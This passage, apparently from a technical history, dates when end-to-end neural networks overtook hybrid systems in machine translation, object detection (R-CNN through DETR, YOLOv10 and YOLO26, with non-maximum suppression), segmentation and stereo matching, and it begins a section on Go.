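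On Arabic–English, the joint model and its variants raised BLEU from 49.8 to 52.8. The baseline already included a neural language model and scored slightly higher than the same group's winning entry in the 2012 competition on this task, which scored 49.5. Without the neural language model, the baseline scored 48.9, so the neural parts together added 3.9 points. The gain on Chinese–English was smaller, from 33.4 to 34.7. Devlin and colleagues also tried the joint model on a much simpler system, where the neural features would have raised its rank in the Arabic competition from tenth of 11 to first.

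Both systems used a hierarchical decoder, which can nest phrases inside one another. Its log-linear score works the same way as in a plain phrase-based decoder.

Much of the gain depended on using the network during decoding. On Arabic web forums, re-ranking 1,000 finished candidates with the main network raised BLEU only from 41.3 to 41.6, while using it during decoding raised the score to 42.9. A decoder without the network can discard promising partial translations before re-ranking begins.

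The network also had to be fast enough to use inside the decoder, which might look up about 1,200 word combinations for every source word. At first these lookups took 10.9 seconds per source word. Devlin and colleagues trained the network so that its raw scores were already close to probabilities, so the decoder no longer had to compare each word with the full vocabulary of 32,000. They also calculated most of the first layer in advance. Together these changes cut the time to less than a thousandth of a second, but lowered the BLEU score by about 0.3.

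Earlier neural translation features had mostly added between 0.2 and 0.6 BLEU to good baselines. Devlin and colleagues wanted to end remaining doubts about neural networks in translation. They suggested designing a decoder around a neural model as a next step. Other researchers were already working on systems without a statistical decoder.

### Three routes on one test

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) compared a phrase-based system, an end-to-end system and a hybrid on the same English–French test. The end-to-end system used two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. The first compressed the source sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the second generated the translation from those numbers, word by word.

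Reversing the source sentence's word order raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because it put the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation. Combining the predictions of five networks raised the score to 34.8. For the hybrid, Sutskever and colleagues used the same five networks to re-rank 1,000 candidate translations from the phrase-based system, giving equal weight to that system's score and the networks' score.

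| System on the 2014 English–French test | Sentence pairs for training | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based baseline | 12 million | 33.3 |
| Baseline with Cho and colleagues' phrase-pair scores | 12 million | 34.5 |
| Neural networks alone (five) | 12 million | 34.8 |
| Baseline with neural rescoring (the same five) | 12 million | 36.5 |
| Best competition entry of 2014 | 36 million | 37.0 |
| Neural networks alone (eight), with a dictionary for unknown words | 36 million | 37.5 |

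In this comparison, the end-to-end system beat the phrase-based baseline by 1.5 points, and the hybrid beat the end-to-end system by 1.7. However, the baseline may have included neural parts. Sutskever and colleagues call it phrase-based, but *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) lists it as a standard system with a neural language model.

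The last row of the table is from Luong and colleagues, who addressed one of the end-to-end system's main weaknesses, its output vocabulary of only 80,000 words. The system wrote an "unknown" symbol for any other word. They ran an alignment program over the training text and trained the networks to add a pointer from each unknown symbol to a source word. A final step looked up that word in a dictionary, or copied it if the dictionary had no entry. "Ecotax" could become *écotaxe*, while the place name Pont-de-Buis stayed as it was.

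This raised the score of eight combined networks from 35.6 to 37.5 and made theirs the first neural system to beat the best entry in a WMT task. It is the earliest candidate for the crossover, only months after Devlin and colleagues' hybrid. But the result covers one language pair, was measured only in BLEU, and needed eight networks plus an aligner and dictionary from statistical translation. The first single network to beat the best conventional system on this test came in 2016, when *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* reported a lead of 0.7 BLEU.

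### The competitions of 2015 to 2017

WMT is a yearly event at which research groups translate the same news texts and human judges compare the results. In 2015 the judges ranked up to five anonymous translations of a sentence at a time. *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) reports 542,732 pairwise comparisons derived from these rankings, and treats systems as tied if the comparisons could not reliably separate them.

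Koehn recalls that the only purely neural entry that year was competitive but lost to statistical systems. The official results are more mixed. The entry, from the University of Montreal, tied for first from English into German, for third from Czech into English, and for sixth from German into English. It came fourth from English into Czech and tenth from Finnish into English.

BLEU made neural translation look somewhat better than human judges did. In *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT'15*, Jean, Firat and colleagues (2015) report the highest BLEU scores into both German and Czech among systems that used only the competition's data, yet the judges placed three systems above theirs for Czech. BLEU underrated rule-based systems, which scored much lower than the judges' opinions would suggest. The human rankings are therefore better evidence for dating a crossover.

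In 2016 the University of Edinburgh entered a neural system in eight of the 12 translation directions. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2016) reports that the system won outright translating German and Czech to and from English. It tied for first in both Romanian directions and from Russian into English. From English into Russian it tied for second, well behind a rule-based system from the company PROMT.

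Koehn's summary that a neural system won "in almost all language pairs" is a little too strong. Edinburgh didn't enter its neural system in Finnish or Turkish, and its phrase-based system shared first place for Finnish-to-English translation. But no statistical system beat Edinburgh's neural system in any translation direction that included both. By 2017, according to Koehn, almost all the entries were neural.

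### What closed the gap

Koehn credits three improvements for the change. The first was attention, the mechanism also used in the attention-based speech recognisers. Early end-to-end translators had to compress a sentence of any length into a fixed list of numbers, and in Koehn's account they did reasonably well on short sentences but poorly on longer ones. (Sutskever and colleagues reported no such trouble after reversing the source sentence.) Attention removed this bottleneck by letting the model draw on every source word each time it wrote a word of the translation. The attention weights partly replace the old word alignment, but the model learns them along with everything else.

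The second improvement was to use word pieces, as in speech recognition. They let a network with a limited vocabulary write any name or compound without Luong and colleagues' dictionary. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on a neural and a phrase-based German–English system with the same BLEU score. The neural system correctly translated 60.1% of words that had never occurred in training, and the phrase-based system 53.2%. But the neural system's mistakes could be harder to spot. The phrase-based system left the unfamiliar verb *einkesselte* ("closed in on") in German, while the neural system wrote that the police had "stabbed" the man.

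The third improvement, back-translation, made up for a lack of parallel text. End-to-end translators, like end-to-end speech recognisers, had no separate language model to train on ordinary text. Researchers at Edinburgh created more sentence pairs by machine-translating ordinary text in the target language back into the source language. For their English–Russian system, they translated two million sentences of Russian news into English and mixed the results with an equal amount of real parallel text. The network still learned to write Russian from genuine sentences, even though the English translations contained machine errors.

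### A late hybrid that still won

Adding these improved networks to a phrase-based system could still help. In *The AMU-UEDIN Submission to the WMT16 News Translation Task*, Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Sennrich (2016) built Edinburgh's attention models for Russian into Moses, a widely used phrase-based decoder. Each neural model became another feature in the log-linear score, with its own weight.

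Neural scoring was slow because a graphics processor (GPU) works efficiently only on large batches, while the decoder normally scores one partial translation at a time. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues had the Moses decoder first extend its partial translations using only the other features. It then sent the ones it kept to the GPU together, corrected their scores, and extended them again. This could discard a good translation before the network had scored it, but it let the decoder keep 1,000 partial translations in each group.

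| BLEU on the 2016 test | Russian to English | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 27.5 | 22.8 |
| Neural alone (four models) | 28.0 | 26.0 |
| Hybrid, as submitted | 29.1 | 25.3 |
| Hybrid, later version | 29.9 | 25.9 |

From Russian into English, the hybrid beat the neural system by 1.1 points and the phrase-based system by 1.6, although memory limits restricted it to three of the four neural models. In the later version, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues averaged the weights of ten saved copies of the network into a single model. This model fitted into memory more easily and raised the hybrid's lead over the four-model neural system to 1.9 points.

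From English into Russian, the hybrid didn't beat the full neural system on BLEU. It contained only two neural models, and those two scored 25.3 without Moses, so the phrase-based part added nothing. This is probably because combining systems tends to help most when they are about equally good, and the neural and phrase-based systems were more than three points apart into Russian, compared with only half a point into English.

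The human judgements are less clear. For Russian into English, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues report that their system alone ranked first among entries restricted to the competition's data, but the organisers' published results show it tied with Edinburgh's neural system and another entry. For English into Russian, it tied with the neural system in both accounts.

The hybrid was also slow. It translated 4.83 words per second on three GPUs, while the phrase-based system translated 40.30 on 24 processor threads. The different hardware makes the speeds hard to compare directly, and Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues thought they could make the hybrid considerably faster by keeping fewer partial translations. A company that adopted it would also have had to maintain two complete translation systems for a gain in only one of two translation directions.

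### Putting phrases into neural systems

By 2017 some researchers had reversed the arrangement, with the neural system producing the translation and the phrase-based one in a supporting role. Zhang and colleagues wanted to catch neural translations that were fluent but left out or invented content. For each of 1,001 neural candidates, they forced a phrase-based decoder to reproduce the translation and recorded how well its phrase table could account for it. Extra rules let the decoder delete or insert a word with a penalty, since otherwise it could not have reproduced most of the candidates.

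Re-ranking with this phrase-based score improved translation from English into four languages. BLEU rose from 34.8 to 35.8 for Chinese, from 41.1 to 43.2 for Japanese, from 15.6 to 16.7 for German and from 24.9 to 27.2 for French. Part of the gain came from a simple translation-length feature. The phrase-based score added 0.8 to 2.1 points over re-ranking with the neural score and length alone. The plain phrase-based system still scored slightly higher for French, at 27.5.

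Dahlmann and colleagues, at eBay, went further and let the neural decoder output whole phrases. When the network's attention was focused on a source word, the decoder also considered translations from the phrase table that started there. On the 2016 German–English test, the phrase-based system scored 29.2, the neural system 32.3 and this hybrid 35.3. About two points of the hybrid's three-point lead over the neural system came from a language model trained on 3.8 billion words of English news that weren't in the neural system's training data. Adding the same language model directly to the neural system didn't help consistently, so the phrases seem to have made the language model more useful.

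The eBay researchers also tested the older arrangement, in which a neural network re-ranks 1,000 phrase-based candidates, on English–Russian product listings. This hybrid scored 23.1 on sellers' descriptions and 25.8 on catalogue descriptions, while the neural system alone scored 26.4 and 28.4. In 2014, Sutskever and colleagues had found that the hybrid scored higher than the neural system alone. The languages and texts were different, but the comparison fits the view that a stronger network loses more by having to choose from an older system's candidates.

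Phrase tables also make mistakes easier to correct. If a phrase-based system makes an embarrassing or legally risky mistake, engineers can find the phrase pair responsible and remove it, or add a fixed translation that overrides it. A neural system has no such list of phrases to edit.

### Where phrase-based systems stayed ahead

Neural systems outperformed phrase-based ones only when they had enough parallel text. Koehn and Knowles trained both kinds of system on increasing shares of an English–Spanish collection with 385.7 million English words. With 1/1024 of it, or about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. With 1/16, or 24.1 million words, the neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7. With the full collection it led by 31.1 to 28.4, and still led by 0.7 when the phrase-based system had a much larger language model.

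Unfamiliar subject matter caused similar trouble. When trained on medical text and tested on law, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based system scored 10.2. The neural output was often fluent but unrelated to the source. A neural system trained on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls", while phrase-based systems tended to leave unknown words in German. Fluent errors are more misleading than untranslated words for somebody trying to get the gist of a foreign text.

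Researchers have since trained networks on related languages with more data and on text without translations. *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argued that neural systems had done badly on small datasets partly because their settings suited large ones. With better settings, they needed far less parallel text to overtake phrase-based systems than earlier work had suggested. The crossover therefore came at different times for different languages, as it did in speech recognition.

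### Google's switch in 2016

In November 2016 Google moved its public translation service to a neural system for several major languages. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) explain in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that neural systems had not been ready earlier because they were slow to train and run, handled rare words badly, and sometimes skipped part of the sentence. Google used low-precision arithmetic and special chips to speed up its system, and split words into pieces to handle rare ones. To discourage omissions, the engineers added a hand-designed coverage penalty to the search, along with a correction for the length of the translation. Those two rules remained, but the system relied mainly on one network trained on sentence pairs.

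Wu and colleagues asked bilingual raters to score translations from 0 to 6, using 500 sentences for each language pair. From English into Spanish, the phrase-based production system averaged 4.885, the neural system 5.428 and human translators 5.504. From Chinese into English, the averages were 3.694, 4.263 and 4.636. Google summarised such results as a 60% reduction in translation errors. This figure is the share of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators that the neural system closed. The share ranged from 58% to 87% across six translation directions.

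The test sentences were fairly simple and appeared without context, and the neural system was compared with Google's phrase-based system rather than the best available hybrid. But human judges rated the neural system higher in every translation direction, and it was trained on far more data than the research groups had. Koehn and Knowles name the translation company Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization as other early adopters of neural translation.

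### The five dates

| Event | Date | Evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid win | 2014 | Devlin and colleagues add 3.0 BLEU to a system that already beat the 2012 winner | 2007 if Schwenk's neural language models count |
| End-to-end debut | 2014 | Sutskever and colleagues beat a phrase-based baseline on a large task | 2013 if earlier, weaker systems count |
| Crossover | 2016 | Edinburgh's neural system wins or ties for first in seven of its eight directions at WMT | 2014 on BLEU for English–French; later for Russian–English and for languages with little data |
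| Deployment | November 2016 | Google's public translation service | Only some languages switched at first |
| Hybrid exit | Not before 2017 | Almost all WMT entries were neural that year | Companies were still developing reversed hybrids, and the date for products is unclear |

The crossover came in 2016, two years after the hybrid win in 2014. The lag is only a few months if the English–French BLEU score is used to date the crossover, and nine years if the count starts with Schwenk's language models in 2007. Deployment also came two years after the 2014 win, or nine years after Schwenk's models. The hybrid exit came at least three years after the 2014 win, or at least ten years after Schwenk's models.

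Counting from 2007 is reasonable, since Koehn describes Schwenk's improvements as large. Counting from 2014 is closer to the method used for speech recognition, where the count also starts from a hybrid with a wide lead that other researchers soon followed. On that basis, the lag was six years shorter in translation than in speech. Four of those years come from the wait for a working end-to-end system, since speech researchers had a winning hybrid in 2011 and a working end-to-end recogniser in 2015, while translation researchers produced both in 2014. The other two come from the time end-to-end systems then took to overtake hybrids, which was about four years in speech and about two in translation.

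## Object detection and other vision tasks

In object detection, a single network overtook the hybrids in 2015, less than two years after the first hybrid win. But one hand-written step remained at the end of the system, and a leading family of fast detectors still uses it by default in 2026. The takeover can be dated to 2015 or to several years later, depending on how important that step is considered.

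A detector takes a photograph and returns a box and a class name for every object in it. It also has to determine how many objects there are, so the length of its output isn't fixed in advance. Early work used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. Later work mostly uses COCO, which is larger and has 80 classes and a stricter scoring rule.

### Network features in an old pipeline

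The detectors of 2010 to 2012 relied on hand-designed features such as counts of edge directions in each small block of the picture. They had almost stopped improving. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, replaced those features with the output of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. Their system, R-CNN, worked in five steps:

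1. Selective search, a hand-built program that merges neighbouring patches of similar pixels, proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object.
2. The system stretches each region to 227 by 227 pixels, and the network turns it into a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, scores that list. There is one SVM for each class.
4. A separately trained regression formula corrects the position and size of the box.
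5. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring box of the same class.

The fairest comparison for R-CNN is with an older detector that used the same selective-search regions but hand-designed features. The older detector's mean average precision on the VOC 2010 test was 35.1, against 53.7 for R-CNN. The best system on the leaderboard had 40.4. Some of R-CNN's lead came from extra data, because its network had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

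More integrated designs existed at the time but did worse. One network, trained to predict box positions directly, scored 30.5 on VOC 2007, compared with 58.5 for R-CNN and 33.7 for a good hand-built detector. OverFeat, which slid a network across the whole picture, was about nine times faster than R-CNN but scored 24.3 on a 200-class test, compared with R-CNN's 31.4. Girshick and colleagues concluded that classical vision tools and deep learning were "natural and inevitable partners".

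"Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation" reports a test of whether R-CNN needed its SVMs, since the network had its own classification layer after training on the detection task. Using that layer instead lowered the score on VOC 2007 from 54.2 to 50.9. The paper suggests that some changes to the training might close the gap.

### Two mergers in 2015

In April 2015, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) described a detector whose network classified the regions and corrected their boxes itself. R-CNN had run its network about 2,000 times per picture, once for each region. Fast R-CNN ran the shared layers once over the whole picture, cut out the part of the result that belonged to each region, and passed it to two output layers, one for class probabilities and one for box corrections.

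A single objective trained both output layers and most of the layers below them. Training box correction afterwards as a separate stage lowered the score from 66.9 to 64.0. Freezing the convolutional layers, so they couldn't adapt to detection, gave 61.4. When Girshick put the SVMs back, the score was 66.8, so they no longer improved the result.

The system still used selective search, which now took most of the running time. Selective search also seemed to help accuracy. When Girshick replaced its regions with about 45,000 boxes spread evenly over the picture, the score of a medium-sized network fell from about 59 to 52.9.

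Two months later Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, replaced selective search with a region proposal network that shared its convolutional layers with the detector. The network places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each position on a grid over the picture, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor it predicts whether there is an object and how to adjust the box to fit it. A typical picture has about 20,000 anchors, but the detector processes only the 300 best proposals. People still chose the anchors' sizes and shapes by hand, and using only one anchor at each position lowered precision by three to four points.

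| System | Hand-built part removed | Replacement | Mean average precision | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN | Hand-designed image features | Features from a network | 35.1 → 53.7 (VOC 2010) | 13 |
| Fast R-CNN | SVMs and separate box regression | Two output layers of the same network | 66.0 → 66.9 (VOC 2007) | 47 → 0.32, without proposals |
| Faster R-CNN | Selective search | Region proposal network | 66.9 → 69.9 (VOC 2007) | 1.83 → 0.20, with proposals |

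*The last two rows use a deeper network than the first, which made R-CNN slower as well as more accurate.*

The last row makes the learned proposals look somewhat better than they were. When Ren and colleagues reran Fast R-CNN with their own code, it scored 68.1, which reduces the gain from 3.0 points to 1.8. They also acknowledge that the timing comparison is unequal, because selective search ran on a CPU and the networks on a GPU. EdgeBoxes, another hand-built proposal method, took only 0.2 seconds per image and was about as accurate as selective search. Still, the learned proposals took 0.01 seconds and, unlike a fixed program, improved when the network did.

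Ren and colleagues trained the two halves of Faster R-CNN in four alternating stages, so their published results don't come from joint training. They also tried training both halves together, with one simplification in how the error passed back through the proposed boxes. This gave similar results and took 25–50% less training time.

YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), another 2015 detector, was simpler still, with no separate proposal stage and no anchors. In *YOLO26*, a review of the YOLO family, Chakrabarty (2026) describes the original as treating detection as a single regression problem and giving up some accuracy in box positions to run in real time. The original YOLO also used NMS.

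Faster R-CNN spread quickly. Several winning entries in the 2015 ImageNet and COCO competitions were based on it, and Ren and colleagues report that Pinterest built it into a commercial system.

### What non-maximum suppression does

All these detectors produce several boxes for the same object because their training treats several boxes as correct. In Faster R-CNN, any anchor that overlaps an object by more than 0.7 counts as a correct proposal, so a single dog can have many correct anchors. This one-to-many assignment gives the network more examples to learn from, but a later step has to remove the duplicates.

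NMS uses the standard measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one of them covers}}$$

Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it reaches a threshold. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring remaining box until it has processed every box.

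Suppose two dogs stand side by side and a network outputs four "dog" boxes. Every box is 100 pixels wide and covers the same rows of the picture, so only the horizontal position matters. The threshold is 0.5.

| Box | Dog | Horizontal position | Score | IoU with the boxes kept so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 0–100 | 0.95 | – | Kept |
| B | Left | 10–110 | 0.90 | 0.82 with A | Deleted |
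| C | Right | 60–160 | 0.80 | 0.25 with A | Kept |
| D | Right | 70–170 | 0.60 | 0.18 with A, 0.82 with C | Deleted |

Boxes A and B share 90 pixels of width and together cover 110, so their overlap ratio is 90/110, or 0.82. NMS correctly keeps one box per dog.

Suppose the right-hand dog stands closer to the other one, and its best box runs from 30 to 130. The box's IoU with A is 70/130, or 0.54, so NMS deletes it and the detector misses a dog. A threshold of 0.6 would keep the box, but it would also keep a badly placed second box for the left-hand dog that ran from 30 to 130. NMS uses only positions and scores, so no threshold can separate these two cases.

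### Matching predictions to objects

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, removed both anchors and NMS by changing the training objective. Their detector, DETR, has 100 output slots, and each gives either a box with a class or the answer "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one slot. Of all possible pairings $\sigma$, it picks the one with the lowest total cost:

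$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}\left(y_i, \hat{y}_{\sigma(i)}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is a real object, $\hat{y}_{\sigma(i)}$ is the prediction in the slot paired with it, and $N$ is the number of slots. "No object" entries pad the list of real objects to length $N$. The cost is low when the slot gives the right class a high probability and its box fits well. In the example of the two dogs, the algorithm would pair one box with each dog, and training would push the other two slots towards "no object", which teaches the network to avoid duplicates.

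Each slot needs information about the others to avoid duplicating their predictions. DETR's slots exchange this information through the attention layers of a transformer. Carion and colleagues checked this by applying NMS to the predictions after each decoder layer. NMS helped after the first layer, when the slots could not yet compare their predictions. After the last layers, it slightly lowered the score because it deleted correct boxes.

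DETR scored 42.0 on COCO, the same as a Faster R-CNN that Carion and colleagues had strengthened with longer training and newer methods. The standard Faster R-CNN scored 40.2. DETR and the strengthened version ran at similar speeds, 28 and 26 images per second. DETR scored much higher on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) but much lower on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). It also needed more training, with 500 passes through the data compared with about 109 for the strengthened Faster R-CNN.

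Even DETR's score depended on a small hand-written rule. When a slot's top prediction was "no object", the program replaced it with the next most likely class. This raised its COCO score by two points compared with leaving those slots out.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether one-to-one matching had improved accuracy. In *NMS Strikes Back*, Ouyang-Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2022) trained DETR-type detectors with the older one-to-many assignment and restored NMS. The older method scored up to 2.5 points higher under the same conditions. They attribute the success of these detectors to the transformer and consider one-to-one matching unnecessary for good performance. If they are right, DETR matched older detectors because its better network made up for the accuracy it lost by removing NMS.

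### How NMS survived in fast detectors

The case for removing NMS is stronger when speed matters, as in a car or a robot. NMS processes boxes one after another, so crowded scenes take longer. In *YOLOv10*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested YOLOv8-S, a small detector from 2023, and measured 2.33 milliseconds for the network and 7.07 for the complete system. NMS therefore took about two thirds of the total time. The delay was shorter in YOLOv6-3.0-S, where everything after the network took only about one millisecond.

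Wang and colleagues removed NMS by training two output branches, or heads, on top of the same network. One head learns from one-to-many assignment and the other from one-to-one assignment. The first gives the shared layers plenty of examples to learn from, and is thrown away after training. The second then supplies one box per object. Both heads rank candidate boxes by the same formula,

$$m = s \cdot p^{\alpha} \cdot \text{IoU}^{\beta}$$

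where $p$ is the score for the class, IoU measures the fit with the real object, and $s$ records whether the box's reference point lies inside that object. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for both heads, the box that is best for one is also best for the other, so the two don't pull the network in different directions.

This change alone lowered YOLOv8-S's COCO score from 44.9 to 44.3 and cut its latency from 7.07 to 2.44 milliseconds. Training with only the one-to-one head gave a score of 43.4. Other improvements to the network raised the score from 44.3 to 46.3 at 2.49 milliseconds, so YOLOv10-S was both faster and more accurate than YOLOv8-S.

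Wang and colleagues also tested each YOLOv10 model with one-to-many training and NMS, which improved the accuracy of the smallest models most. The smallest gained 1.0 point, the next 0.5, the three after that 0.2 each, and the largest nothing. The paper's explanation is that one-to-one matching requires the network to tell very similar candidate boxes apart, and small networks have too little capacity to do this well.

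Not all later detectors dropped NMS. In Chakrabarty's table of the YOLO family, every version from 2015 to early 2024 uses it. YOLOv10 doesn't, but YOLO11 (2024) and versions 12 and 13 (2025) use it again. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (March 2026) still describes most YOLO-based detectors as dependent on NMS. It presents a line of fast transformer detectors descended from DETR, starting with RT-DETR, as a better alternative.

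The company Ultralytics released YOLO26 in January 2026. Like YOLOv10, it has two heads, one that needs NMS and one that doesn't, and Ultralytics keeps both after training so users can choose. At first the model used the head without NMS by default, and Ultralytics told users to expect NMS only in certain cases, such as with software formats for some phones and embedded chips that couldn't run that head. Ultralytics has since made NMS the default for accuracy, though users can switch it off. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), the developers' paper from June, also uses the NMS version in its main comparison with rival detectors.

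The same comparison shows that a good detector doesn't need NMS. Among small models, the transformer detector DEIM-S scores 49.0, ahead of YOLOv12-S at 48.0 and YOLO11-S at 47.0. Eleven years after Faster R-CNN, the best choice still depends on the network, its size and the chip it runs on.

### 2015 or 2020?

Vision researchers usually reserve "end-to-end" for detectors that don't need NMS to remove duplicate detections. This usage makes sense because Faster R-CNN's training objective rewards duplicates, so the network isn't trained to produce the final list of objects. *Group DETR* (2022) lists Faster R-CNN under "non-end-to-end detection", and *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) calls DETR the first method with an end-to-end objective for predicting a set of objects. Carion and colleagues wrote in 2020 that end-to-end learning had brought large advances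 in translation and speech recognition but not yet in detection.

By the threshold used for speech and translation, end-to-end learning took over detection in 2015. By then a single network could find regions, extract their features, classify them and correct the boxes, and it could learn all these steps together. Anchors and NMS are leftover parts, like the second pass in Google's speech recognisers or the coverage penalty in its translation system, although detectors depend more on NMS than the translation system did on its coverage penalty. Faster R-CNN's staged training weakens the case for 2015, but YOLO, which appeared the same year, supports that date without relying on separately learned proposals.

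The results also fit a 2015 crossover better than a 2020 one. Faster R-CNN beat the best hybrid on the same data with the same underlying network, and its successors won that year's competitions. In 2020, DETR only tied with Faster R-CNN. If NMS counts as a hybrid part, then end-to-end detection first appeared in 2020, and the best candidate for the crossover is 2024, when YOLOv10 beat YOLOv8 on both accuracy and speed at all five sizes they share.

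### Image classification: almost no hybrid stage

Image classification went from hand-designed features to a single network in one step. Convolutional networks were common in the 1990s, then lost ground to SVMs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, a large convolutional network, on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It classified images much more accurately than its rivals in that year's ImageNet competition. No hybrid had won by a wide margin before then, so we can't measure how long end-to-end learning took to replace a winning hybrid.

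This is probably because classification has such a simple output. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so it needs no proposals and has no duplicates to remove. Systems for some other tasks then used the finished network as a component. R-CNN's first network had AlexNet's design, and Girshick and colleagues mention work that used AlexNet as a source of features for several recognition tasks. In this case, the hybrids came after the end-to-end system and were built on it.

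At the workshop for the 2012 ImageNet competition, researchers argued about how far AlexNet's success in image classification would carry over to object detection. It carried over within about a year, but only with the neural network as one component of a pipeline.

### Semantic segmentation: a random field that tidied the edges

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as "road" or "cat". A classification network can do this with a few changes, but its output is blurry because its upper layers describe large areas of the picture. Chen, Papandreou and colleagues dealt with this in their DeepLab system by adding a conditional random field (CRF) after the network (*Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs*, 2014).

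A CRF scores a complete labelling of the picture. It rewards labels to which the network gives a high probability and penalises different labels for pixels that are close together or similar in colour. In a fully connected CRF, these penalties apply to every pair of pixels. If the network's "cat" label spills onto a green lawn, the CRF tends to move the boundary back to the edge of the fur. People wrote the form of these penalties by hand. DeepLab reached a record 71.6% on VOC 2012, measured by intersection over union between the predicted and true areas of each class.

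The second version still had the same two parts. *DeepLab* (2016) describes the system as a chain of two well-established modules and lists that simplicity as an advantage. Its network could process eight pictures per second on a graphics processor, while the CRF took half a second per picture on an ordinary processor. The third version, in 2017, dropped the CRF, and the network produced the final labels without a separate clean-up step. By then, changes to the network had improved how it captured both detail and context.

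### Stereo matching: a learned cost in a classical optimiser

Stereo matching estimates distance from two photographs taken side by side. Nearby objects shift more between the two than distant ones, so a program can estimate distance by finding how far each pixel has moved. Classical programs first score how well each pixel matches at every possible shift. An optimiser then chooses shifts that match well and vary smoothly across the picture.

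The census transform, a hand-made matching cost, compares each pixel with its neighbours. It records a 1 for every neighbour brighter than the central pixel and a 0 for the others (*A Comparative Study on Deep-Learning Methods for Dense Image Matching*, 2022). The cost of matching two pixels is the number of positions at which their strings of 1s and 0s differ.

MC-CNN replaced this kind of count with a small network trained to predict whether two patches show the same point, but kept the optimiser, semiglobal matching. In *Computing the Stereo Matching Cost with a Convolutional Neural Network* (2014), the hybrid had the lowest error on KITTI, a test on street scenes, with 2.61% against 2.83% for the next best method. The network took 95 of the 100 seconds needed for each pair of images, and semiglobal matching took three. A longer paper, *Stereo Matching by Training a Convolutional Neural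 Network to Compare Image Patches* (2015), reports the lowest error at the time on three benchmarks and a version up to 90 times faster. The method also kept several classical post-processing steps.

Researchers then moved the optimiser into the network. *Deep Stereo Matching with Dense CRF Priors* (2016) fed MC-CNN's costs into a CRF that formed part of one trainable model. *End-to-End Learning of Geometry and Context for Deep Stereo Regression* (March 2017) presented GC-Net, which learned the whole path from two pictures to a map of shifts. Its designers no longer wrote the steps of the classical pipeline by hand, but they deliberately gave the network a layer or group of layers for each main step, in the same order.

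### The five dates

For object detection, the dates are:

| Event | Date | Evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid win | 2013 | R-CNN leads the best older detector by 13 points on VOC 2010 | 2014 for the revised system with these scores |
| End-to-end debut | 2015 | Faster R-CNN and YOLO | 2013 if OverFeat counts; 2020 if NMS rules a system out |
| Crossover | 2015 | Faster R-CNN beats Fast R-CNN with selective search | 2024 or later if NMS rules a system out |
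| Deployment | About 2016 | Pinterest uses Faster R-CNN | Ren and colleagues give no exact date |
| Hybrid exit | Between 2016 and 2020 | By 2020, Carion and colleagues' account of modern detectors has no place for SVMs or selective search | Not yet if NMS counts as a hybrid part |

In object detection, end-to-end systems overtook hybrids two years after the hybrids' win, the same lag as in translation. If non-maximum suppression (NMS) counts as a hybrid part, the lag is at least eleven years, and hybrids are still in use after thirteen.

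For the other three tasks, only the first three dates have reasonable support:

| Event | Image classification | Semantic segmentation | Stereo matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid win | None before the takeover | 2014, DeepLab | 2014, MC-CNN, by a small margin; 2015 on three benchmarks |
| End-to-end debut | 1990s, on smaller problems | 2014, with the fully convolutional networks that DeepLab built on | 2017 at the latest, GC-Net |
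| Crossover | 2012, AlexNet | About 2017, when DeepLab dropped the CRF | Probably about 2017 |

The lag is about three years in segmentation and two or three in stereo matching, though both crossover dates are rough.

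## Go: neural networks inside tree search

Object detectors usually lose no more than a point or two of accuracy when non-maximum suppression is removed. Go programs still use a hand-written step that matters far more, the search through possible continuations of the game. If this search counts as a general method, end-to-end learning replaced hybrid Go programs in 2017, two years after the first clear hybrid win, but if it counts as a hand-built part, no end-to-end system has replaced them.

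### Tree search before the networks

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) gives two reasons why Go was harder for computers than chess. A player has hundreds of legal moves for most of the game, compared with perhaps fifty in chess. It is also harder to estimate who is winning, because counting stones is a poor guide, while counting pieces in chess gives a fair first estimate.

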